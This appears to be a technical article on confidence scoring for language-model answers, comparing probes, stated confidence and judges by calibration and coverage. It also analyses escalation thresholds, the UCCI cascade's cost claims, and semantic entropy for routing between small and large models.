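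| Score | AUROC | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Text classifier (XGBoost) | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 75.2% | 17.8% |
| Text classifier (linear) | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.056 | 0.18 | 74.6% | 9.0% |
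| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Judge (Gemma) | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence (Gemma) | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

### How a useless gate gets a low ECE

The probe lets 62.1 percent of the answers skip review at 95 percent accuracy. No threshold on stated confidence reaches even 90 percent accuracy among the accepted answers. An operator comparing the two by ECE alone would still choose stated confidence, because its ECE is 0.07 and the probe's is 0.22.

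Gemma's stated confidence takes only eight values across the validation set, and nearly all the answers have the same one. That value is close to the fraction of answers that are right, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy is small. But the resolution is only 0.012, less than a fifth of the probe's.

This kind of low ECE depends on the difficulty of the questions. A score stuck at 0.87 has an ECE of 0.07 if 80 percent of the answers are right, and 0.47 if 40 percent are. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is a property of a score and a set of questions together, not of the score alone. For example, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, factual questions from four sets of increasing difficulty. The ECE of its stated confidence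 was 0.18 on the set where it got 73 percent right, 0.44 at 44 percent, 0.53 at 27 percent and 0.66 at 7 percent.

The small number of values also limits where the operator can set the threshold, because answers with the same score must all skip review or all go to review. The judge score takes 13 values. A threshold near the top accepts 0.5 percent of the answers at better than 97 percent accuracy, but the next one down lets in enough errors to push accuracy below 90 percent, so the judge score has the same coverage for both targets in the table.

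Larger models also produce few distinct confidence values. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions, covering 25 combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence gave a median of six distinct levels for setting a threshold, and in the median case 58 percent of the answers shared a single level. Asking the models for three decimal places made the ranking of answers worse in all six cases tested. Asking ten sub-questions per item and combining the answers with a trained formula raised the median to 228 levels, but it required ten times as many calls and improved the ranking in only 4 of the 25 combinations.

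Scores that take many values can also give low coverage at a high accuracy target. Laya's scores spread over a continuous range and lie close to the diagonal of the calibration curve, so its low ECE isn't caused by bunching. It covers 57.3 percent of the answers at 90 percent accuracy but only 0.2 percent at 95 percent, because too many of its highest-scored answers are wrong. Coverage at a high accuracy target depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking, whereas AUROC averages over the whole ranking. The probe's AUROC is only 0.08 above those of the text classifiers, but its coverage at 95 percent accuracy is nearly three times that of the best text classifier.

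At that target, the probe lets about 6,650 answers skip review, and roughly 330 of them are wrong. Of the 4,060 or so that go to reviewers, 43 percent are wrong, compared with 19 percent of all answers.

### What Platt scaling repairs

The raw probe has a Brier score of about 0.16 on these questions, the same as a constant forecast of 0.81, because its reliability error of 0.07 offsets its resolution of 0.064. An operator who compared only Brier scores could wrongly conclude that the probe's scores don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

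Alves and Vermeersch then applied Platt scaling, fitting it on nine tenths of the validation answers and testing it on the remaining tenth, in rotation. The probe's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the lowest of the eight. The other seven scores also had an ECE of 0.02 or less after scaling. Brier scores were then lower for methods with higher resolution: 0.10 for token probability and the text classifiers, 0.13 for Laya and the judge, and 0.15 for stated confidence. Scaling did not change the ranking of answers or the AUROC, so stated confidence still had no usable threshold.

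The probe needed so much correction partly because of how it was trained. About 75 percent of the training answers were right, and to balance the two classes the training loss gave each right answer only a third of the weight of a wrong one. With a weight w on right answers, the loss is smallest when the score is

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

where q is the true probability that the answer is right. With w = 1/3, a true probability of 0.75 becomes a score of 0.50, and 0.90 becomes 0.75. In log odds, every score drops by the same amount, ln 3, or about 1.1. The order of the answers therefore survives, and Platt scaling can add the missing amount back.

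Differences in grading added to the problem. SQuAD's training questions have one reference answer each, but its validation questions often have several, so the same answer was more likely to be marked correct in validation than in training. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the validation answers against a single reference, accuracy fell from 81 to 74 percent and the probe's reliability error fell by about half.

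Evidence from medicine suggests that the balancing wasn't worth doing. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets after balancing the classes by adding or removing cases, which has a similar effect to weighting. AUROC changed by 0.01 or less on average, while the Brier score rose by 0.03 to 0.08. Probes aren't inherently underconfident. The probe that Xi and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.015 without rescaling, on new questions of the kind it was trained on.

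### Too little confidence and too much

The probe and the text classifiers are underconfident, while Gemma's stated confidence is mostly overconfident. If the operator reads the score as a probability and releases only answers that score at least 0.90, both kinds of error cause problems. With an underconfident score, a group of answers that are right 90 percent of the time might be scored at 0.75. They go to review, and the operator pays for checks that mostly find nothing wrong. With an overconfident score, a group that is right 80 percent of the time might be scored at 0.95. Those answers are released, and one in five is wrong. Reviewers will notice that most of the answers they check are right, but nobody is assigned to look for errors in the released answers.

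At a cut-off of 0.5, stated confidence has a false-confidence rate of 91 percent, and almost no right answers fall below the cut-off. The probe's false-confidence rate is 18 percent, but its false-uncertainty rate is 24 percent. Some of the difference between the two scores comes from the probe's scale, since 0.5 on the raw probe corresponds to a true probability of at least 0.75. Coverage at a fixed accuracy is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the scale.

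It also makes the direction of miscalibration irrelevant, provided the operator chooses the threshold from graded answers. For the probe, a raw threshold of 0.53 reached 95 percent accuracy. The table's thresholds were chosen and tested on the same answers, which could make the results look better than they are, so Alves and Vermeersch also chose each threshold on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. The probe's coverage at the 95 percent target fell only from 62.1 to 61.9 percent. With a threshold chosen for 97 percent accuracy, the linear text classifier's accepted answers were only 94.2 percent correct on the held-out data, so its error rate was nearly twice the target. The classifier had accepted only about 3 percent of the answers, so its threshold was based on a few hundred cases.

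Alves and Vermeersch give no guarantee that the error rate will stay below the target. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, show how to add one to a similar gate, which decides when to accept a judging model's verdict. They count the errors among the accepted verdicts in a labelled sample and use the Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate the highest true error rate still plausible given that count. A threshold qualifies only if that upper limit is below the target. Even with no errors, an operator would need 59 accepted answers to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 5 percent. For the probe, 5 percent errors among 6,650 accepted answers give an upper limit of about 5.5 percent, so guaranteeing 5 percent would require a slightly stricter threshold. The bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, and an operator who searches through many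 thresholds needs a stricter version. Both require new questions to resemble the labelled ones.

### Six unfamiliar datasets

Alves and Vermeersch applied the scores, without retraining, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, drawn from sources including biomedical abstracts, film plots, school exams and science textbooks. Gemma answered 65 percent of these questions correctly.

The probe still ranked answers best on every dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.82 against 0.73 for token probability. Among answers at or above the old cut-off of 0.5, the share of errors rose from 5 to 12 percent. The probe scored 79 percent of correct answers below the cut-off on textbook questions, but only 6 percent on a set of simple factual questions.

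Choosing a new threshold on the new answers restored 95 percent accuracy, but coverage fell to 20.7 percent, a third of its earlier level. That is a best case, because the threshold was tested on the answers used to choose it. No other score covered more than 0.4 percent.

Coverage had to fall somewhat because a larger share of the new answers were wrong. At 95 percent accuracy, even a perfect ranking could cover only 69 percent of the new answers, compared with 85 percent of the original ones. The probe's coverage fell by much more than this maximum did. More wrong answers received high scores, but the study can't separate the effect of harder questions from that of a weaker ranking.

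Alves and Vermeersch used only the final layer, which may have made the transfer worse. Xi and colleagues tested probes at every depth of Qwen3-14B and an 8-billion-parameter model. Probes about 60 to 65 percent of the way through worked best, and performance on unfamiliar datasets declined closer to the output. Choosing a better layer wouldn't remove the need for new labels, though. When Xi and colleagues moved their probe from trivia to mathematics problems, its ranking of answers still held up, but its probabilities were no longer reliable.

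### Would a larger model change the result?

The study used one small model, and 98.5 percent of the validation questions came from SQuAD. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the judge had an AUROC of 0.66 and the probe 0.62, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which was better. The judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, so its poor result is weak evidence of how a stronger judge would perform. Both authors work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study, and their code isn't public.

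Stated confidence from larger models often ranks answers much better. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected it from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. All four Gemma 3 models scored below 0.57, so Gemma 2's 0.57 may partly reflect a weakness of that model family. Size isn't the only factor, since GPT-5.4 reached only 0.65. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested three inexpensive models at marking student work. Claude Haiku's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.86, while Gemini Lite's, which took three distinct values, had an AUROC of 0.68.

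A probe doesn't always rank answers better than stated confidence does, either. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two on a model trained to forecast events. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Rescaling the stated confidence might be enough for that model, but it wouldn't help with Gemma 2.

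Some much stronger models still bunch their scores. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers, and 83 percent were correct. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. It was right 95 percent of the time at 90 or above and 65 percent of the time in the 80s, though only 20 answers fell in the 80s. The grading program marked some correct answers wrong, so both models' true accuracy may be somewhat higher.

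## A two-model cascade that turns calibrated error into an escalation threshold

An operator who knows what a success is worth can set the threshold from prices, without first choosing a tolerable error rate. Suppose a correctly handled request is worth $1, the large model succeeds on 93 percent of requests, and escalating costs an extra $0.10. If the small model's answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, escalation adds 23 points to the chance of success, which is worth $0.23 on average and exceeds the cost. If the answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, escalation adds only three points, worth $0.03, and the operator loses money.

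### The escalation rule

Let p be the probability that the small model's answer is right, q the probability that the large model's answer would be right, V the value of a success and c the extra cost of escalating. Keeping the answer is worth pV on average, and escalating is worth qV − c. The shop should escalate when

(q − p) × V > c

which is the same as p < q − c / V. In the example, the threshold is 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83. The cost of the small model's run doesn't appear because the shop has already paid it. V is really the difference between a success and a failure, so if a wrong refund also costs $2 to put right, V is $3 and the threshold rises to about 0.90.

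The rule gives a single threshold only if q is the same for every request, but in practice a large model's success varies. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) derives the two-model rule as a cut-off on the quality gained per extra dollar, and treats a fixed cut-off on difficulty as an approximation. In its example, a cut-off of 0.80 upgrades requests with an expected quality of 0.79 even though they gain only 0.01, and never upgrades requests at 0.81, however much they would gain. The approximation still often works well. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that simple confidence thresholds can match more complex changes to how the models are trained, and analyses when the thresholds fall short.

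The rule also works only if p is accurate. In the shop's 200-decision log, a threshold of 0.83 on the raw scores keeps the 130 requests scored 0.95 or 0.85 and escalates the other 70. But the requests scored 0.95 actually succeed 80 percent of the time, and those scored 0.85 succeed 70 percent of the time, so the shop should have escalated them too. Escalating each of the 80 requests at 0.95 would have gained $0.13 at a cost of $0.10, for a total net gain of $2.40. Escalating each of the 50 at 0.85 would have gained $0.23 at the same cost, for a total net gain of $6.50. Not escalating either group loses the shop $8.90.

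The shop earns $21.10 from its 70 escalations, so overconfidence costs it about 30 percent of the $30.00 available. With accurate probabilities, it would send every request in the log to the large model and see that it doesn't need a cascade at these prices.

### How UCCI sets its threshold

Kotte (2026), in *UCCI* (Uncertainty-Calibrated Cascaded Inference), built a cascade that corrects its probabilities before choosing a threshold. The queries came from a company's photo-management system, where people type short searches such as a camera model and an aperture. The model has to extract up to six such details and return them as JSON. The small model has 4 billion parameters and the large one 12 billion. They take 47 and 142 milliseconds per query on the same type of chip, so Kotte sets the small model's cost at 1 and the large model's at 3.02.

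The router first computes the token margin, which is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely, at each position in the answer. A margin near 1 means the model had one clear candidate, and a margin near 0 means two were almost tied. The router averages the margins over the whole answer and subtracts the average from 1 to get an uncertainty score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a margin of 0.98 and one, in the name of the lens, with a margin of 0.08. The average margin is 0.89 and the uncertainty is only 0.11, because the doubtful token is just one of ten in the average.

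Isotonic regression then turns the uncertainty into a probability of error. Kotte fitted the regression on 22,500 hand-labelled queries, counting an answer as an error unless every field was exactly right.

To set the threshold, Kotte ran both models on another 15,000 queries and looked for the value that reached an F1 of 0.91 over the extracted details at the lowest cost. The small model alone scores 0.847 and the large one 0.932. The remaining 37,500 of the 75,000 queries served as the test set.

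Kotte also proves that a threshold is the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, among routers that see only the uncertainty score. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The large model costs more than the small one.
- The large model's accuracy is the same whichever queries the router escalates.
- The router has the true probability of error at each level of uncertainty.

Every escalation then costs the same extra amount, and its expected gain in accuracy is the large model's accuracy minus the small model's probability of being right. The best queries to escalate are therefore the ones the small model is most likely to get wrong. The router escalates queries in order of decreasing error probability until it reaches the target.

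The second assumption held on average, with the large model scoring an F1 of 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. But its accuracy does depend on the query, since it scored 0.89 on cameras and 0.86 on lenses, and at least 0.95 on the other four types of detail. The experiment also doesn't match the proof, because an answer with one wrong field out of three counts as a complete error when fitting the map but loses only part of the credit in F1. The query most likely to contain an error therefore isn't always the one where escalation adds the most F1.

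On the test set, UCCI reached the target at an average cost of 2.08. Kotte reports this as a saving of 31 percent over using the large model for every query, with a 95 percent interval of 27 to 35 percent. ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.03, compared with 0.08 under temperature scaling. These ECEs come from the 22,500 queries used to fit the map, and Kotte gives none for the test set. The 0.03 is odd because isotonic regression assigns each merged group its observed error rate, so ECE on the fitting data should be zero with any bins that keep equal scores together.

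### What the 31 percent saving leaves out

The cost formula assigns an escalated query a cost of 3.02, which covers only the large model. But the router can't compute the average margin until the small model has finished its answer, so running both models brings the cost to 4.02.

If e is the share of queries escalated, the average cost under Kotte's formula is 1 + 2.02e, so a cost of 2.08 means that UCCI escalated about 53 percent of queries. Counting both model runs for each escalated query raises the average cost to 1 + 3.02e, or about 2.61, and reduces the saving from 31 to 13 percent.

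An operator could beat that without any confidence score. Sending a random 74 percent of queries straight to the large model and the rest to the small one would also give an F1 of about 0.91. No query would run on both models, so the average cost would be about 2.50, a saving of 17 percent. This is approximate because the F1 of a mixture isn't exactly the average of the two F1s.

Kotte also reports savings for hypothetical cost ratios of 5 and 10. The table applies both calculations to them.

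| Cost of the large model (small model = 1) | Reported saving | Saving with both runs charged | Saving from random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 37% | 27% | 21% |
| 10 | 42% | 37% | 23% |

The cascade beats random assignment once the large model costs about 3.6 times as much as the small one. The uncertainty score is informative, since using it reaches the target with 53 percent of queries escalated instead of 74. But the two models in this system are too close in cost for the savings from fewer escalations to cover running the small model on every query. At the shop's ratio of twenty, the missing charge would hardly matter.

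### Does calibration change which queries escalate?

Kotte concludes that "calibration, not threshold tuning, is the part of the pipeline worth engineering," based on a comparison of UCCI with three other routers at the same F1. UCCI cost 2.08, compared with 2.18 for a conformal router, 2.24 for a threshold modelled on FrugalGPT, and 2.31 for a threshold on entropy, another measure of token uncertainty.

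The conformal router is the informative comparison because it uses the same token margin as UCCI but without the isotonic map. That map never decreases, so any threshold on the calibrated probability selects the same queries as some threshold on the raw score. The map can assign the same probability to different raw scores, but these ties can only reduce the number of thresholds available to UCCI.

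So better probabilities can't explain the gap between 2.08 and 2.18. Both routers rank the queries in the same order, but the conformal router escalates about 58 percent of them instead of 53. Its cut-off is set to control an error rate, whereas UCCI uses the cheapest cut-off that meets the F1 target. The extra escalations should have given the conformal router a slightly higher F1. Escalating everything that UCCI keeps would raise F1 by 0.022, so another 5 percent of queries would add something like 0.002, which disappears when Kotte rounds F1 to two decimals. The 2.18 also lies inside UCCI's own interval of about 1.96 to 2.20.

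Kotte does not test a threshold on the raw margin, chosen by UCCI's rule on the same validation queries. It should cost the same 2.08, apart from differences caused by ties. Kotte compares isotonic regression with uncalibrated scores, but reports ECEs for that comparison, not costs. UCCI's advantage over the entropy router may well be real, since entropy ranks the queries differently, but that would be evidence for using the margin rather than for calibrating it.

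The same limit applies to a system that picks the best of several answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing correction never changes which answer the system picks.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, build the priority of ordering into their method for deciding whether a company can rely on an agent. In their account, routing by threshold mainly needs a score that orders cases well, and calibration becomes necessary only when someone reads the number as a probability. They ask that raising the threshold should never lower the success rate among the accepted cases. The operator then measures two quantities at each threshold:

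reliability = (share accepted × success rate among accepted) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

cost = cost of the agent's run + (share reviewed × cost of a review)

The operator picks the cheapest threshold that meets a reliability target. Neither formula uses the numerical value of the confidence score. The second includes the cost of running the agent on every case, which UCCI's formula should also have included.

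Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5 and 72.8 percent, but Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60. With thresholds chosen on half the cases and tested on the other half, both systems met a 76 percent reliability target, but Sonnet 5 needed human review for 29.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 for 39.2 percent.

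Coarse confidence scores may explain part of that gap. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of the 16, at 0.71, and the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3, yet 61.9 percent of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9 percent for MiniMax-M3. Too many of Qwen's answers shared the same confidence, so the nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct values, and no threshold short of reviewing every case was good enough. Chatrath and colleagues based these figures on a hypothetical review in which reviewers got 90 percent of their cases right. When they lowered that to 80 percent, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53 to 76 percent across all systems and targets.

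Even so, they are right about routers like UCCI. With one pair of models, a fixed accuracy target and validation data from the same workload, the operator can choose the threshold directly from the validation results. UCCI's threshold doesn't depend on prices, so it stays the same when the cost ratio goes from 3 to 10.

### When the router needs a probability

The shop's rule depends on prices, so its threshold changes whenever they do. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the 200-decision log at four escalation costs, first with the raw scores and then with each group's observed success rate.

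| Extra cost of escalating | Threshold | Escalated using raw scores | Escalated using observed rates | Loss from using raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.83 | 70 | 200 | $8.90 |
| $0.20 | 0.73 | 70 | 120 | $1.50 |
| $0.30 | 0.63 | 40 | 70 | $0.90 |
| $0.45 | 0.48 | 40 | 20 | $1.40 |

In the first three rows the raw scores are too high, so the shop escalates too little. In the last row it escalates too much, because the requests scored 0.45 actually succeed 55 percent of the time and aren't worth $0.45 to escalate. The raw scores rank the groups correctly, so the right cut-off would produce the best decision in every row. But the shop would have to find a new cut-off from the log for each price, while with calibrated scores it only has to recalculate q − c / V.

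A calibrated score also works when the value of a success differs between requests. If a success is worth $0.50 for one customer's question and $10 for another's, and escalation costs $0.10, the thresholds on the score are 0.73 and 0.92.

A router with several models to choose from needs probabilities for a different reason. It should pick the model with the highest pV − c, so it has to compare scores across models. Suppose V is $1, one model has a score of 0.80 and costs $0.02, and a second has a score of 0.90 and costs $0.10. The router picks the second, because its pV − c is $0.80 and the first model's is $0.78. If the second model's scores run five percentage points too high, its actual pV − c is $0.75, and the router should have picked the first. This mistake can happen even if each model's scores rank its own answers perfectly.

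*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) uses calibrated confidences in this way for longer cascades. It models how the confidences of successive LLMs vary together and uses the result to calculate all the thresholds. In cascades of three or more LLMs, this reduced the area under the cost-error curve by a small amount, an average of 1.9 percent on six benchmarks. The method also makes long cascades much faster to tune.

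Recalibration can improve the ordering if the operator fits a separate map for each type of request. In the earlier example, where refunds and address changes all score 0.8 but the refunds succeed more often, separate maps would rank the refunds above the address changes, which a single map can't do. But Pishehvar and colleagues point out that a more flexible method, estimating success rates from a handful of similar examples, can only disturb the order when success already rises or falls steadily with a raw score.

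A calibrated score is most attractive on a new workload, where the operator has no outcomes from which to choose a threshold. If the calibration carried over, the operator could set the threshold from prices alone. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on small open models that could answer a question or abstain. The score was the recalibrated probability a model gave to its own answer being true. When Moon recalibrated the score on the test questions and set the threshold at 0.5, the models earned more than when the prompt simply told them to answer or say "I abstain". When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of trivia questions, the models earned less than with that instruction at a threshold of 0.75. An operator without labels from the new workload cannot check whether the score is still calibrated there.

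### Why the rule belongs outside the model

It would be simpler to state the prices in the prompt and let the model decide when to hold back. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models act on such prices. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)λ on average, so it pays only if

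p > λ / (1 + λ)

Penalties of 1, 10 and 100 give thresholds of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, where a threshold of 0.85 means a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

Ten models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly abstained more as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, so they kept answering questions even when that confidence implied an expected loss of points. Wang and colleagues then explicitly told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this made almost no difference.

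Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round strongly predicted whether it would abstain in the second. They also altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the activations towards the pattern found on high-confidence questions made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more. The models also responded to thresholds stated in the prompt, though not accurately. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10 percent.

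The two results are compatible if models use their confidence but don't reliably adopt the cut-off that the prices imply. Moon's experiments fit that reading, at least for small models. Across 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. An operator who wants prices to control escalation should therefore have ordinary code compare the score with the threshold.

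Wang and colleagues applied the λ / (1 + λ) rule themselves to each model's stated confidence, which helped, but not enough on hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, every model's average score improved at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Yet all ten models stayed below zero, the score for never answering. Their ECEs on those questions ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so many wrong answers had stated confidence high enough to pass even a strict threshold.

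## Whether small-model uncertainty predicts that a larger model will help

The price rule p < q − c / V treats the large model's chance of success, q, as a constant. If q is lower on the requests that the small model gets wrong, some doubtful answers aren't worth escalating even when the large model is cheap. Pishehvar and colleagues ran both models on every question and checked whether the small model's uncertainty predicted which questions the large model helped with.

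### Semantic entropy

Their main uncertainty score was semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's repeated answers spread over different meanings. Suppose the shop asks its small model ten times how much to refund for the lamp. Six answers amount to $80, three to $72 and one to $88. The groups' shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Dividing the entropy by ln 10, its value when all ten answers differ, gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, where ten matching answers would score 0. The answers D, A, B, D and C from Mudgal's small model score 0.83 on this scale, although the model's token probabilities indicated no uncertainty.

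A separate language model groups two answers together if each implies the other. Pishehvar and colleagues first grouped full answers, but this failed even on simple questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Several answers named Canberra but added different invented details, so they did not imply one another and the entropy was near its maximum. The team then extracted a short final answer from each sample before grouping. The answer from the largest group counts as the small model's answer.

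Semantic entropy is poor at detecting errors that the model repeats across samples. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of only 0.58 for telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with at least 0.77 for trained probes.

### Three targets on the same 250 questions

The main test used 250 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The small model was Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, sampled ten times per question, and the large one was Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Their accuracy figures imply these counts:

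| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

Pishehvar and colleagues scored both semantic entropy and a simple measure of difficulty, the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, against three targets.

| Target | Questions that meet it | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
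| The small model is wrong | 157 | 0.871 | 0.649 |
| The large model is right (predicted by a low score) | 121 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| Escalation turns a wrong answer into a right one | 50 | 0.734 | 0.522 |

Entropy is much better at finding the small model's errors than at finding useful escalations. A detector that flagged all 157 of the small model's errors and nothing else would still have an AUROC of only 0.73 for useful escalation, because it couldn't separate the 50 errors that the large model fixes from the 107 that it doesn't. Entropy is already at that level, so better error detection alone would help little on these questions.

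The first result is also more stable. On a second sample of 150 questions, the AUROC was 0.863 for small-model errors and 0.648 for useful escalation. With fresh answers to the original 250 questions, the values were 0.862 and 0.682.

Useful escalation should peak at medium difficulty, where only the large model succeeds, so a score that rises with difficulty sends the questions both models get wrong to the large model first. That is consistent with the difficulty measure's near-chance AUROC of 0.522 for useful escalation. The GSM8K results don't show the peak directly, though. Pishehvar and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the rate of useful escalation among questions of similar difficulty. This version could have captured a peak, but its AUROC was 0.499. The difficulty measure counts solution lines, which may be too crude a guide to what these models find hard.

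Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, turns the argument into a formula. For each model, let π be its accuracy and let A be the AUROC with which the small model's confidence predicts that this model is right. Define

G = π × (1 − π) × (A − 0.5)

The average accuracy gain over random escalation, taken across all escalation rates, is the small model's G minus the large model's G. On the 250 questions, this is 0.087 − 0.035 = 0.052, or about five percentage points. The gains that Pishehvar and colleagues measured at individual escalation rates peak at 9.3 points and average about five. If entropy had not predicted the large model's success at all, the average gain would have been nearly nine points.

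Bouchard also simulated confidence scores for cascades of up to three models. Every score predicted its own model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9. As a growing share of the signal came from how many other models failed the question, the gain over random escalation fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, which is worse than escalating at random. An operator looking only at the AUROC for small-model errors would not have noticed either drop.

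One remedy is to train the score to predict the benefit of escalating. Bouchard trained a score on the text of the question and answer to predict the difference between the two models' correctness. On four of five benchmarks, two-model cascades gained more accuracy with this score than with one trained on the current model's correctness. On TriviaQA, the gain over the best affordable single model was 7.2 points instead of 5.3. Pishehvar and colleagues trained a probe on useful escalation and raised its AUROC from 0.733 to 0.895, but the test set had only 26 questions.

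### Checking for difficulty in disguise

Before testing on GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues had a promising result on arithmetic problems they generated themselves. On 96 problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. The runs differed only in their random samples, so the team treats gaps below about 0.04 as noise.

They then scored each problem by the number of digits in its numbers times the number of operations, which a few lines of code can compute from the question. This score had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. Ten model answers per problem had added nothing that the operator couldn't get from this score, and the team withdrew the result.

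Entropy passed the same control on GSM8K, where it outperformed difficulty by 0.22. It did so even though the difficulty measure came from the reference solution, which a working router doesn't have. Entropy must therefore distinguish between problems that take the same number of steps. For predicting the large model's success, however, entropy and difficulty were nearly equal, at 0.639 and 0.633. The small model's uncertainty seems to reveal little about the large model beyond how hard the question is.

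The difficulty control also revealed a router that needs less compute and no sampling. It stores both models' results on past questions, finds the stored questions most similar to a new one and combines their results by voting. On the arithmetic problems, it predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. But the same lookup recovered a problem's difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so the team expected it to fail where a question's wording doesn't indicate its difficulty. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.23 and the AUROC fell to 0.518, close to chance.

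### What a perfect router could gain

A perfect router, or oracle, escalates only when the small model is wrong and the large one is right, so it gets a question right whenever either model does. The oracle headroom, its accuracy advantage over always using the large model, is therefore the share of questions that only the small model gets right. On GSM8K this was 22 of 250, or 8.8 percentage points. On the arithmetic problems it was 2 of 96, or 2.1 points, even though the large model was far more accurate than the small one.

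Pishehvar and colleagues recommend calculating headroom before testing any score, since a benchmark with so little of it can't show a router beating the large model on accuracy. They go too far in suggesting that no router could then show a useful win, because a router could still avoid most calls to the large model. On the arithmetic problems, a perfect router would have slightly exceeded the large model's accuracy while escalating only 28 of the 96.

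### The price of the samples

If a small-model answer costs 1 and a large-model answer costs 12, taking ten samples per GSM8K question and escalating 56 percent of the questions costs an average of 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 per question, more than the 12 it costs to send every question to the large model. The team's first cost formula obscured this because it counted all ten samples as one unit. UCCI's formula similarly left out the cost of running the small model on escalated queries.

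The AUROC for small-model errors was about the same with five samples (0.865) as with ten (0.862), but fell to 0.791 with three. With five samples, routing on entropy alone cost 11.6 and answered 52.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 48.4 percent for the large model. Combining entropy with token probabilities lowered the cost to 9.8 and the accuracy to 50.8 percent.

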